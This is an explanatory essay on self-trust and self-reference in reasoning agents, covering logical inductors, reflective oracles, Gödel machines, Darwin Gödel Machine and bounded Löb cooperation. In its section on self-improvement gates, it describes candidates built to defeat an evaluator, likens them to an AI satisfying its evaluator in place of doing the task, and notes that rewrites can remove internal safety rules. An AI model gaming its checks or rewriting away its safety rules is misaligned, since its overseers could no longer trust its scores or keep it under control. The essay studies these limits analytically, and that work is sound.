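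The standard contains no rules about how to reason, but traders can profit from bad reasoning. If the price of a sentence kept rising above 0.6 and falling below 0.4 forever, a trader could earn at least 0.2 per share each time by buying low and selling high. Every price therefore eventually settles on some value. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in some very distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1 long before anyone could calculate the digits.

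The program that sets the prices works roughly like this:

1. It goes through a list of all efficient traders and ignores trader number k until day k.
2. It gives each trader several budgets and stops each version of the trader before its possible losses exceed its budget.
3. It scales the versions down so that their combined losses have a limit, and adds up their orders as if they came from a single firm.
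4. Each day, it finds prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. If the firm wants to buy a sentence, the price must be higher, up to 1, where a buyer has nothing to gain. If it wants to sell, the price must be lower. Because orders change gradually, a fixed-point theorem ensures that suitable prices exist.

The most the firm can gain halves each day, so its total gain is limited. If an efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted versions could too. The firm would then gain without limit, because the combined losses of all the other versions are limited. This contradicts the limit on the firm's total gain, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

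Self-defeating sentences have the same effect as before. Suppose that each day the market prices a new sentence, "today's price of this sentence is below one half". These prices approach one half. A trader that bought whenever the price was just below one half and sold otherwise would profit every time, but a trader's order has to change gradually as the price changes, so it is nearly the same just below one half as just above it.

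### What a logical inductor believes about itself

Suppose a market's list contains the theorems of Peano arithmetic. On day n, the market prices the statement that no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction, where f can be any computable function, even one that grows too fast for anyone to check all the proofs in practice. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, each of these statements is a theorem, because a long enough calculation would confirm it. If the price kept returning to a value below 0.9, a trader could make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying a share, waiting for the theorem to appear on the list and collecting the payment. So the prices approach 1, and this amounts to trust in Peano arithmetic up to any computable bound.

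The argument also works for a stronger theory, such as ZF. If ZF is consistent, a market given only the theorems of Peano arithmetic will assign a probability approaching 1, as n grows, to the claim that ZF has no contradiction with fewer than f(n) symbols. This follows from the rule that no efficient trader should be able to exploit the market, without any new axiom. An agent that relies on proofs in Peano arithmetic, by contrast, could not approve a successor that reasons with ZF.

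The statement that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction of *any* length is different, because the theory neither proves nor disproves it. Its price settles strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share at a price below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on. The shares would cost less than 1 in total, but no theorem would ever rule out that they all pay. A trader could sell shares in the same way if the price rose towards 1. The theorem does not give the final price, which could be 0.99 or much less.

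Logical inductors also trust their future selves. Suppose that the market considers a sentence A and asks what would follow if its own price for A on some much later day were above 0.8. Given that assumption, its price for A today should be at least about 0.8. More exactly, for a series of such sentences,

price of "A is true and the later price is above 0.8" ≥ 0.8 × price of "the later price is above 0.8",

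apart from an error that approaches 0 as the days go by. By the later day the market may have seen vastly more theorems, and today's market relies on its judgement without knowing what it will be. Löb's theorem generally prevents a consistent theory from trusting its own proofs in this way.

The theorem needs a slightly blurred version of "above 0.8", in which a price barely above 0.8 hardly counts. Otherwise the sentence "my later price is at most 0.8" would be a counterexample. Its price approaches 0.8, which leaves a probability of about 0.2 that the later price is above 0.8. But the sentence is false whenever its later price is above 0.8, so the left side of the inequality would be near 0 and the right side near 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With the blur, a reasoner can trust itself in almost all cases and still be unsure about sentences that refer to its exact prices.

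These theorems give no useful limit on how long the learning takes. The prices converge to a coherent assignment that accepts the theorems of arithmetic, and the argument with program D shows that no program can compute such an assignment even roughly. If a program could calculate how many days each price needs to come within 0.1 of its final value, another program could wait that long and read off the price, so no program can calculate this for every sentence. The market would also still meet the standard for a logical inductor if someone replaced its prices for the first billion days with nonsense.

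This kind of self-trust covers only later versions of the same market. An agent that wants a successor with a different design could trust it only after it had made good predictions. If the successor is efficient enough for a trader to copy, the market can learn to rely on it. But that is little help if one bad successor can do irreversible damage before it has a track record.

### Trusting an argument one has not seen

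A logical inductor would also be slow to give weight to a good argument. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives the example of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. Treating the primality of x and x + 2 as independent gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, and so infinitely many in all. Known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. Most people who follow this argument become more confident that there are infinitely many twin primes. A logical inductor would not do so automatically, and would learn to give such arguments weight only after they had predicted well.

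Arguments of this kind are defeasible, which means a new consideration can overturn them. The same calculation implies that there are infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime, an estimate that fails once someone notices that one of the two numbers is always even. The calculation also gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, but it has none. The missing consideration there was much harder to find. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either.

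Christiano and colleagues, who worked at the Alignment Research Center, wanted a program that could weigh such arguments. Their heuristic estimator would take a statement and any number of arguments and return a best guess at the statement's probability. They listed six properties it should have, including that its estimates add up correctly and agree with any proofs it is given, that it ignore irrelevant arguments, and that it treat quantities as independent until given a reason not to. They knew of no estimator with all six.

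They suggest that Löb's theorem may not prevent such an estimator from trusting itself. Suppose someone shows it an argument that there is a second argument that would convince it of A. If it trusts itself, it should raise its estimate for A without seeing the second argument. A proof-based agent could do this only with the reflection principle "if I can prove A, then A is true", which is where Löb's theorem applies. The estimator doesn't need such a principle. It treats the existence of a convincing argument as a reason to believe A, but it need not give a high probability to the general claim that whatever could convince it is true, because a further argument might convince it of the opposite.

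With this kind of self-trust, an estimator might conclude that its own axioms are consistent. Christiano and colleagues use ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice. For each finite set of its axioms, ZFC can prove that the set is consistent, and it can also prove that all these proofs exist. An estimator that accepts the existence of an argument as good evidence would assign probability 1 to the consistency of each finite set. There are only countably many finite sets, so it would also assign probability 1 to all of them being consistent. Any contradiction in ZFC would use only finitely many axioms, so the estimator would conclude that ZFC as a whole is consistent.

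Christiano and colleagues call this part of their paper ungrounded speculation and advise most readers to skip it. The argument does not distinguish good axioms from bad ones. Every theory that adds axioms to ZFC in the same language proves that each finite set of its own axioms is consistent, even if the theory contains a contradiction that nobody has found. An estimator that had accepted inconsistent axioms would be just as confident until the contradiction turned up. The step from "each finite set" to "all finite sets" also relies on countable additivity, which forced the reflective reasoner to believe in nonstandard numbers.

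A diagonal argument shows that these estimators, too, cannot become permanently confident of every truth. Let K be the sentence "no arguments will ever make the estimator permanently confident of K". If some arguments did, K would be false, and the estimator could never become permanently confident of K's negation, which would be true. If no arguments did, K would be true, and the estimator would never become permanently confident of it. Christiano and colleagues know of no similar obstacle to a weaker requirement, that arguments should never push the estimate for a true statement to 0 permanently. An estimator could meet this requirement even if its estimates for some sentences never settled and it remained uncertain whether it met the requirement.

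In 2024 the three of them and two colleagues argued that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, which is another form of self-trust. They found obstacles to designing an estimator that is accurate on average in two test problems. The 2022 argument is therefore a possible way around Löb's theorem for a kind of reasoner that nobody has yet defined.

### Agents that predict their equals

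An agent often has to predict other agents that are as capable as itself and are trying to predict it. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each player is a program that chooses only after calculating what the other will show, neither calculation can finish.

*A Foundation for Classical Game Theory* is the subtitle of *Reflective Oracles* (2015), in which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano avoid this regress with an imaginary device that answers questions about programs. The programs can toss coins and can also put questions to the device. Each question names a program and a number p, and asks whether the program prints 1 with a probability above p. The device is a reflective oracle if it follows these rules:

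- If the program prints 1 with a probability above p, it answers yes.
- If the program prints 0 with a probability above 1 − p, it answers no.
- In all other cases it may answer at random, with any odds.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program will print 1 with probability above one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle were more likely to answer yes, the program would print 0 more than half the time, so the rules would require the oracle to answer no. If it were more likely to answer no, the rules would require it to answer yes. The oracle must therefore answer yes exactly half the time. A fixed-point theorem again ensures that some oracle has answer probabilities that satisfy the rules for every question at once.

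An agent can use such an oracle to make decisions. Suppose it has two actions, and each leads to a reward between 0 and 1. It writes a program that tosses a coin to choose one of the actions and simulates the result. For the first action, the program prints 1 with a probability equal to the reward. For the second, it prints 0 with a probability equal to the reward. If the expected rewards are v₁ and v₂, it prints 1 with probability

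(1 + v₁ − v₂)/2,

which is above one half exactly if the first action is better. The agent asks the oracle about this program and follows the answer. If the oracle answers at random because the actions are equally good, the agent loses nothing.

The simulated world can contain other agents that use the same oracle. In matching pennies, suppose the oracle's answers made the player who wants to match show heads more than half the time. The opponent would then always show tails, so the first player would do better to show tails too. The only stable outcome is for both players to show heads and tails with equal probability. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers to questions for which any fixed answer would be wrong, not from a rule that tells the players to randomise.

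### From an imaginary oracle to guesses that settle

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. That means a program can make guesses that approach the true odds of each answer, but nobody can tell how close any given guess is.

They also proved that programs cannot use this oracle to decide the halting problem. If they could, they could also calculate the odds of its answers to any precision, because those odds are limit-computable. A program could then calculate the odds of the oracle's answer to a question about the program itself and do the opposite of the likelier answer. Its output would be fixed, because it would no longer depend on a random answer. The rules would require the oracle to predict that output with certainty, but the output would be the opposite of the oracle's prediction.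 The oracle is possible only because programs can use its answers but cannot calculate the odds behind them.

The title refers to a problem that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. They proved that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each player's initial beliefs give some probability to the strategies the others use. That probability is the "grain of truth". It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. The class of all computable strategies fails because the best response to beliefs that cover all of them can be uncomputable. Strategies that use a reflective oracle form a class that works, and it includes every computable strategy.

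*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, 2025) reports that the 2016 version did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem entirely correctly. It supplies a solution, showing that in a known, infinitely repeated game, players who update their beliefs by the usual rules of probability come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

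Wyeth and colleagues also cover players who do not know which computable game they are in. These players use Thompson sampling, picking one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true. They too approach an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues also construct an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them and has consistent beliefs about its own policy. All the strategies are limit-computable.

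In all these results the agents share one oracle, but many different oracles satisfy the rules. Suppose two drivers approach each other and will pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle could lead both to keep left, and another could lead both to keep right. If each driver used a different oracle, both would expect to pass safely, but they would crash. The theory explains how minds of equal power can model one another without a regress, but it assumes that they have already agreed on how to settle questions that have more than one consistent answer.

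### How much one principle can do

According to the last section's argument, a mind needs a new principle each time it comes to trust a stronger reasoner. Logical induction is the best counterexample so far, because a single rule that people wrote down and can check leads a program to trust ever longer stretches of its own theory and of stronger ones. It can also distinguish between theories. If a theory is inconsistent, the list will eventually contain a proof that the contradiction exists, and the market's price for the theory's consistency will fall to 0.

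A defender of the argument can reply that this is only learning in the limit. For any single theory, a simple guesser that assumes consistency until it finds a contradiction also ends up right. The reply is fair about final verdicts, but the market also learns from other theories and assigns each statement a probability long before the calculation that would settle it. The market makes new axioms unnecessary only for a mind that can act on a high probability. A mathematician who wanted to *prove* that ZF is consistent would still need a further axiom.

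A logical inductor cannot decide the halting problem, because it is a program. The reflective assignment of probabilities is not computable, but it does not have to be powerful enough to decide halting either. If an assignment violates the conditions of coherence and reflection, a program can detect the violation in finitely many steps from close enough approximations of its values. By a theorem that Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare published in 1972, if conditions of this kind can be satisfied, they have at least one solution that no program could use to decide halting. A reasoner can therefore have beliefs about its own probabilities that are accurate to within any margin, and still be unable to find out whether Antihydra ever halts.

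## Whether the results hold for machines with limited time and memory

Most of the reasoners considered so far have as much time and memory as they need. A real machine has to finish within its lifetime, and working on proofs leaves it less time for everything else. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a self-improving machine that takes this lost time into account. It may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

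### A machine that proves its own improvements

Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, describes a machine that starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world by some ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher has axioms about the hardware, the software running on it, the environment and the goal, which is typically to collect as much reward as possible before the machine's life ends. It tries out rewrites and proofs together until it has proved a statement of this form:

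expected reward if the machine makes this rewrite now > expected reward if it carries on as it is.

The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every such rewrite is "globally optimal" if the axioms are consistent. This follows because the alternative to rewriting now is to continue the search, which includes making any better rewrites the machine would find later. A proof that rewriting now is better than continuing the search therefore also shows that it is better than waiting for those later rewrites.

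The theorem establishes optimality only relative to the machine's goal, axioms and initial search. A rewrite that makes the machine one per cent better can count as globally optimal even if a far better rewrite exists, provided the current searcher would need longer than the machine's lifetime to find the better one. The theorem also needs the axioms to be true and not just consistent, since a machine with consistent but false axioms about its hardware could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

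The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will find any rewrite. Proving the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is harder than it looks, although Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy. A faster searcher is useful mainly because the machine can act sooner on what it proves, so the proof requires some assurance that what the machine proves will be true. This assurance is the kind of reflection principle that causes the Löbian obstacle.

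Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because its time is too short. He replies that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, "humans cannot do much either". This is true of people who insist on a proof from the same axioms, but engineers constantly make changes that they have only tested, and mathematicians sometimes adopt new axioms. If a rewrite is useful, some other machine has axioms strong enough to prove that it is. The limit is therefore on which rewrites a given machine can approve, and a person can understand the principle the machine works by in a few minutes.

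Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. They argue that in practice nobody can prove most changes beneficial. An extra tool, for example, may help a coding agent built on one language model and hinder an agent built on another. Their system begins with a single coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system scores each new version that can still edit code on programming problems and adds it to an archive, from which it chooses the parents of later versions. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents.

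The language model and the procedure for choosing parents stayed fixed. The system also assumes that an agent with a better score is better at modifying itself. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine is guided by the productivity of whole lines of descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's idea, in which the value of a rewrite includes the value of the later rewrites it leads to.

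### Why no automatic check is perfect

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic check on self-improvement could be perfect. They treat agents as programs and the check as a "gate", a program that receives the current agent and a proposed replacement and always halts with a verdict of "accept" or "reject". A perfect gate would accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

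No perfect gate exists, even for a very simple measure of performance. Let an agent score 1 if it prints 1 when given the input 0, and let it score 0 if it prints anything else or runs forever. Suppose the current agent prints 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a programmer can write a candidate that runs the gate on the candidate's own text and then makes the verdict wrong:

| Gate's verdict | What the candidate prints | Why the verdict is wrong |
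|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | The candidate is no better than the current agent |
| Reject | 1 | The candidate is better than the current agent |

Moser and colleagues show that a task easier than judging every candidate is also impossible in general. No program can always search a list of proposals and return one improvement if the list contains any, even if it can read the code that generates the list. In their counterexample, the generator proposes one special candidate, followed by endless copies of the current agent. The special candidate prints 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if the searcher doesn't.

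Randomness does not help either. If a gate tosses coins and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most one third, another program can simulate every sequence of tosses and return the more likely verdict, which would make that program a perfect gate. Keeping the gate secret may prevent an attacker from writing the candidate that defeats it, but such a candidate still exists.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to one that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. The proof by Moser and colleagues adds an explicit candidate that exploits the gate. They compare this candidate to an AI system that learns to satisfy its evaluator instead of doing the task.

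The theorem shows that no single gate can answer a certain question in every case. It doesn't show that there is an improvement no gate can recognise, because the special candidate calls only one gate, and a different gate can judge it correctly. The gate also loses very little by rejecting this candidate, since the candidate then only prints 1, and the gate can accept a one-line program that does the same. A perfect gate would have to recognise an improvement however obscure its code.

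Some improvements are harder to recognise, however clearly someone writes them. A test might accept a predictor only with a proof, in a sound theory, that it learns all sequences up to a very high complexity. By Legg's second theorem, such a test will never accept any predictor.

### Gates that are allowed to miss improvements

A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update. A more useful cautious gate accepts an update only if it comes with a proof that the new agent is better. Moser and colleagues give the Gödel machine as the standard example and show that every such gate misses infinitely many improvements. The first agent in a pair may score 0 by running forever, and no program can list every agent that does so. A program therefore can't list all the pairs in which the second agent is better, though it can list all the pairs for which a proof exists.

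Suppose the current agent searches for a contradiction in the set theory ZF and prints 1 if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, this agent scores 0, and a program that simply prints 1 is better. A gate that reasons with ZF understands the new program fully but cannot approve the change. To do so, it would have to prove that the old agent scores 0, which means proving that ZF is consistent.

A variant in Schmidhuber's paper solves this problem by letting the machine also accept a rewrite that it can prove will not make things worse. Since 1 is the highest possible score, a record of the new program printing 1 is enough proof. A gate with this rule can accept every real improvement that comes with such a record and will never accept a worse agent, though it will also accept some changes that make no difference. This small change in the standard of proof therefore removes the gap for the score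 that Moser and colleagues use. The gap returns for goals that no finite run can confirm, such as never causing harm.

Moser and colleagues also point out that their theorems do not constrain a gate that relies on a person's verdicts, because such a gate is not a program that always halts. But Charlesworth's argument would still apply if some program could reproduce those verdicts.

### Perfect checks within a time limit

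Perfect gates become possible if the score depends only on what an agent does within a fixed number of steps, T. A gate that considers a fixed number of candidates can run each one for T steps and accept any that scores higher than the current agent. A candidate can no longer run the gate and then do the opposite, because the gate spends T steps on each candidate, so a candidate that ran it would run out of time and score 0.

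This method requires the gate to have more time than the agents it tests. A company that tests a small program on a large computer can meet this requirement. But an agent that wants to know how its successor will behave over the next year cannot simply run it for a year first, at least if both have equally fast hardware. The agent has to use shorter tests or reason about the successor's code.

Short tests can mislead an agent even when they are accurate. Moser and colleagues construct a series of agents in which every update raises the measured score and lowers the true one. For ten tasks, some of the agents look like this:

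| Updates so far | Right within the time limit (measured score) | Right but late | Wrong | Right in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the agent faster at one task and unable to do another. The test doesn't register this loss because the lost answer would have come too late to count. This happens without any attempt to fool the test and without any program referring to itself. The loss matters only if late answers are useful, since otherwise the test score is the right measure.

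Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. The problem is therefore the ordinary one of choosing a good test. The decline is easy to understand and visible in the table.

### Programs that simulate themselves

A system might also examine its own workings and decide what to change, instead of testing a successor from outside. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that lasting self-improvement without human help requires this kind of introspection. In the 1940s, John von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. Drawing on his idea, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that introspection is a similar threshold for self-improvement.

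The construction uses the recursion theorem to obtain a program that simulates its own code for T steps. It then adds an evaluator, which assesses the result of the simulation, and a modifier, which uses the assessment to produce a new version of the code. Each new version can repeat the process on itself. The time limit ensures that each simulation ends.

They prove that such a program can reach any other program through a finite series of rewrites. But the proof relies on exhaustive search and makes no use of the evaluator's assessments. The program works through all possible texts until it has stored the right one, and then installs it. The theorem does show that such a system can come to *use* any method that a program can carry out, which agrees with the earlier conclusion that the stronger claim is false if grasping a principle means using it.

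They also prove, using Rice's theorem, that no program can decide for every possible successor whether that successor meets a given standard of performance. Like the result about gates, this means that a system able to rewrite itself into anything cannot always tell whether the result would be good. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang infer that a safety rule inside the system's code is never completely secure, because some series of rewrites removes it. They conclude that a rule is unconditionally safe only if something outside the system enforces it. Those rewrites are possible, but a system with a good evaluator might never make them.

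They also claim to prove that any self-contained system that can make any edit it chooses to its own code must contain a description of itself and a means of interpreting it. They argue that a system cannot leave the rest of its code unchanged without being able to produce all of it. This is true of a system that builds each successor from scratch, but a computer can overwrite one part of its memory and leave the rest alone without being able to reproduce it.

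If the program takes both its parts from the Gödel machine, with a proof checker as the evaluator and Schmidhuber's proof search as the modifier, it makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine. The optimality theorem therefore applies to it, under the same conditions.

None of these theorems proves that introspection is the threshold for lasting improvement. A program that prints its own text fits on one line, so a system can refer to itself without being capable. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang themselves note that actual progress also depends on the evaluator and the modifier.

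Zhang, Yuan and Zhang separately conclude that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", a fragmentary and unreliable knowledge of themselves. The evidence they review is mixed. Binder and colleagues found in 2025 that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it. In the same year, Song and colleagues compared 21 models and found no sign of such privileged self-knowledge. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang add that there is no evidence that deployed models can inspect and control their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. There are also far too many weights for a model to read as text at once.

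They describe this as an assessment of how the models are built, which does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. The next design could make it outdated. No theorem about self-reference prevents an engineer from giving a model tools to read and edit the file that contains its weights. Experiments would be needed to find out whether the model could use them well.

### What shrinking gains prove

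In the preprint *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) claims a more general limit on growing AI systems. Majumdar considers a series of systems, each able to solve every task the previous one could. The tasks and their probabilities stay fixed, and a system's capability is the chance that it can solve a task drawn at random. Majumdar proves that the gain in capability from one system to the next must eventually shrink towards zero.

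The proof uses only the fact that this chance never falls and cannot exceed 1, so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. The theorem doesn't determine when that will happen or how capable the systems will be by then. Suppose successive systems solve 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and then 100 per cent of the tasks. The gains grow at every step and then stop because no tasks are left. This series satisfies the theorem, and so does one that levels off at 2 per cent.

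Majumdar's theorem also makes the strong assumption that the set of tasks is fixed. Yudkowsky argues that insight is endless because a mind that learns more finds new problems worth solving. The theorem excludes such problems, so it cannot count against his argument.

Majumdar gives a more exact bound for prediction. If a system uses all hypotheses of up to n bits and gives shorter ones more weight, allowing one more bit changes its expected error by at most twice the total weight of the hypotheses longer than n bits. If the class of hypotheses is as broad as Solomonoff's, this total weight approaches zero more slowly than any computable function that does so, because some enormous lengths have very short descriptions. The bound therefore gives no general way to calculate how long the hypotheses must be before further gains are small.

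The last part of the preprint applies the theorems of Rosser, Tarski and Löb to systems that reason with a formal theory. Majumdar concludes that every sufficiently expressive system of this kind leaves some logical tasks unresolved. This is the weaker claim applied to logical questions. The limits are permanent only for a fixed system, since the next system in the series may have a stronger theory. The result also doesn't show that the unresolved tasks are common enough to affect the system's overall score.

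### Löb's theorem for short proofs

Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, whereas a real machine can only search for proofs up to some limit. This makes a surprising difference. For any statement A and any fixed number k, a theory such as Peano arithmetic can prove

if A has a proof of at most k symbols, then A is true.

The theory can prove the conditional "if A has a proof of at most k symbols, then A" because there are only finitely many strings of that length or shorter. If one of them is a proof of A, the theory proves A and therefore the conditional. If none is, checking them all gives a proof in the theory that A has no such proof, and the conditional again follows. A machine with a limit on the length of its proofs can thus, in principle, prove that it may rely on every proof it could find.

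In practice, the machine doesn't have time to check every string. With a hundred different symbols and a limit of a thousand symbols per proof, there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings. Logicians have found much shorter ways to prove that no proof of up to k symbols ends in a contradiction, but the length of these proofs still grows with k. A single argument that worked for every limit would avoid this growth.

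Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that Löb's theorem applies to arguments of that kind. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose the theory proves, in a single argument that covers all k,

if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true.

The theory then proves p(k) itself for every k above some threshold. If the theory can verify a proof in a number of symbols proportional to the proof's length, it is enough for f(k) to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

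The proof follows the usual one for Löb's theorem but keeps track of lengths:

1. By a diagonal construction, there is a statement ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k)". Here "short" means at most g(k) symbols, where g grows more slowly than f but faster than log k.
2. If ψ(k) has a short proof, the theory can also prove that it has one, using somewhat more symbols. Together, these proofs give a proof of p(k) that is still within f(k) symbols.
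3. By the assumption, p(k) is then true. The theory has now shown that if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k). That is what ψ(k) states, so the theory has proved ψ(k) for all large k at once.
4. To apply this general proof to a particular k, the theory only has to write down k, which takes about log k digits. So ψ(k) really does have a short proof when k is large.
5. It follows that p(k) is true for all large k, and the theory has proved it.

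If p(k) is always the false statement 0 = 1, the result is a version of Gödel's second theorem. For each k, a consistent theory can prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1 within f(k) symbols, but it cannot prove this for all k at once. A stronger theory can, so the theorem does not identify a principle that no finite mind can grasp. For a machine with limited time, however, a proof that is too long to write down may be useless. This difficulty applies to the Gödel machine's proposed speed-up, which requires a proof that justifies later rewrites and is short enough to find.

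### When Löb's theorem helps

Löb's theorem has mostly been an obstacle so far, but Critch uses the bounded version to show that programs can cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

Critch considers players that are programs able to read each other's code. One, FairBot, searches for a proof of up to k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two copies of FairBot meet, each search seems to depend on the outcome of the other, so one would expect both to fail. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

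Both copies cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be the statement that two copies with the limit k cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies will find one and cooperate, so p(k) is true. This implication follows from the program, and the theory can prove it for all k in one argument. The bounded theorem then implies that the theory proves p(k) for all large k and that the copies find a proof within their limit.

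An agent that wants to approve a successor generally cannot prove conditionals of this kind, but FairBot's designer makes this one true by writing a program that acts on the proof. The two programs also don't need identical text to cooperate. Earlier programs of this type cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so they would have defected against a version written in another programming language, or even one with an extra comment.

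Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, restate the result for a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They have formalised this kind of game in the proof checker Lean 4, and believe they are the first to do so with limits on the programs' resources. Lean has checked every outcome they report, except where the outcome depends on an open question about the length of a proof. In those cases, Lean has checked that the outcome depends on that question. So people and computers can use this form of self-reference and also verify why it works.

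Proof software can also use a reflection principle without limiting the length of proofs. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented one in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic. They added an axiom that a very large infinite set exists, which let them build a model of the logic inside the logic. Whatever the original logic proves is true in the model, and they showed how to carry that truth over to ordinary statements. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the theory that states the reflection principle has an axiom that the theory it describes lacks. They used an endless hierarchy of such axioms to extend the method to systems that replace themselves. The software can state the principle and check each step of a proof that relies on it, but the new axioms have to be assumed without proof.
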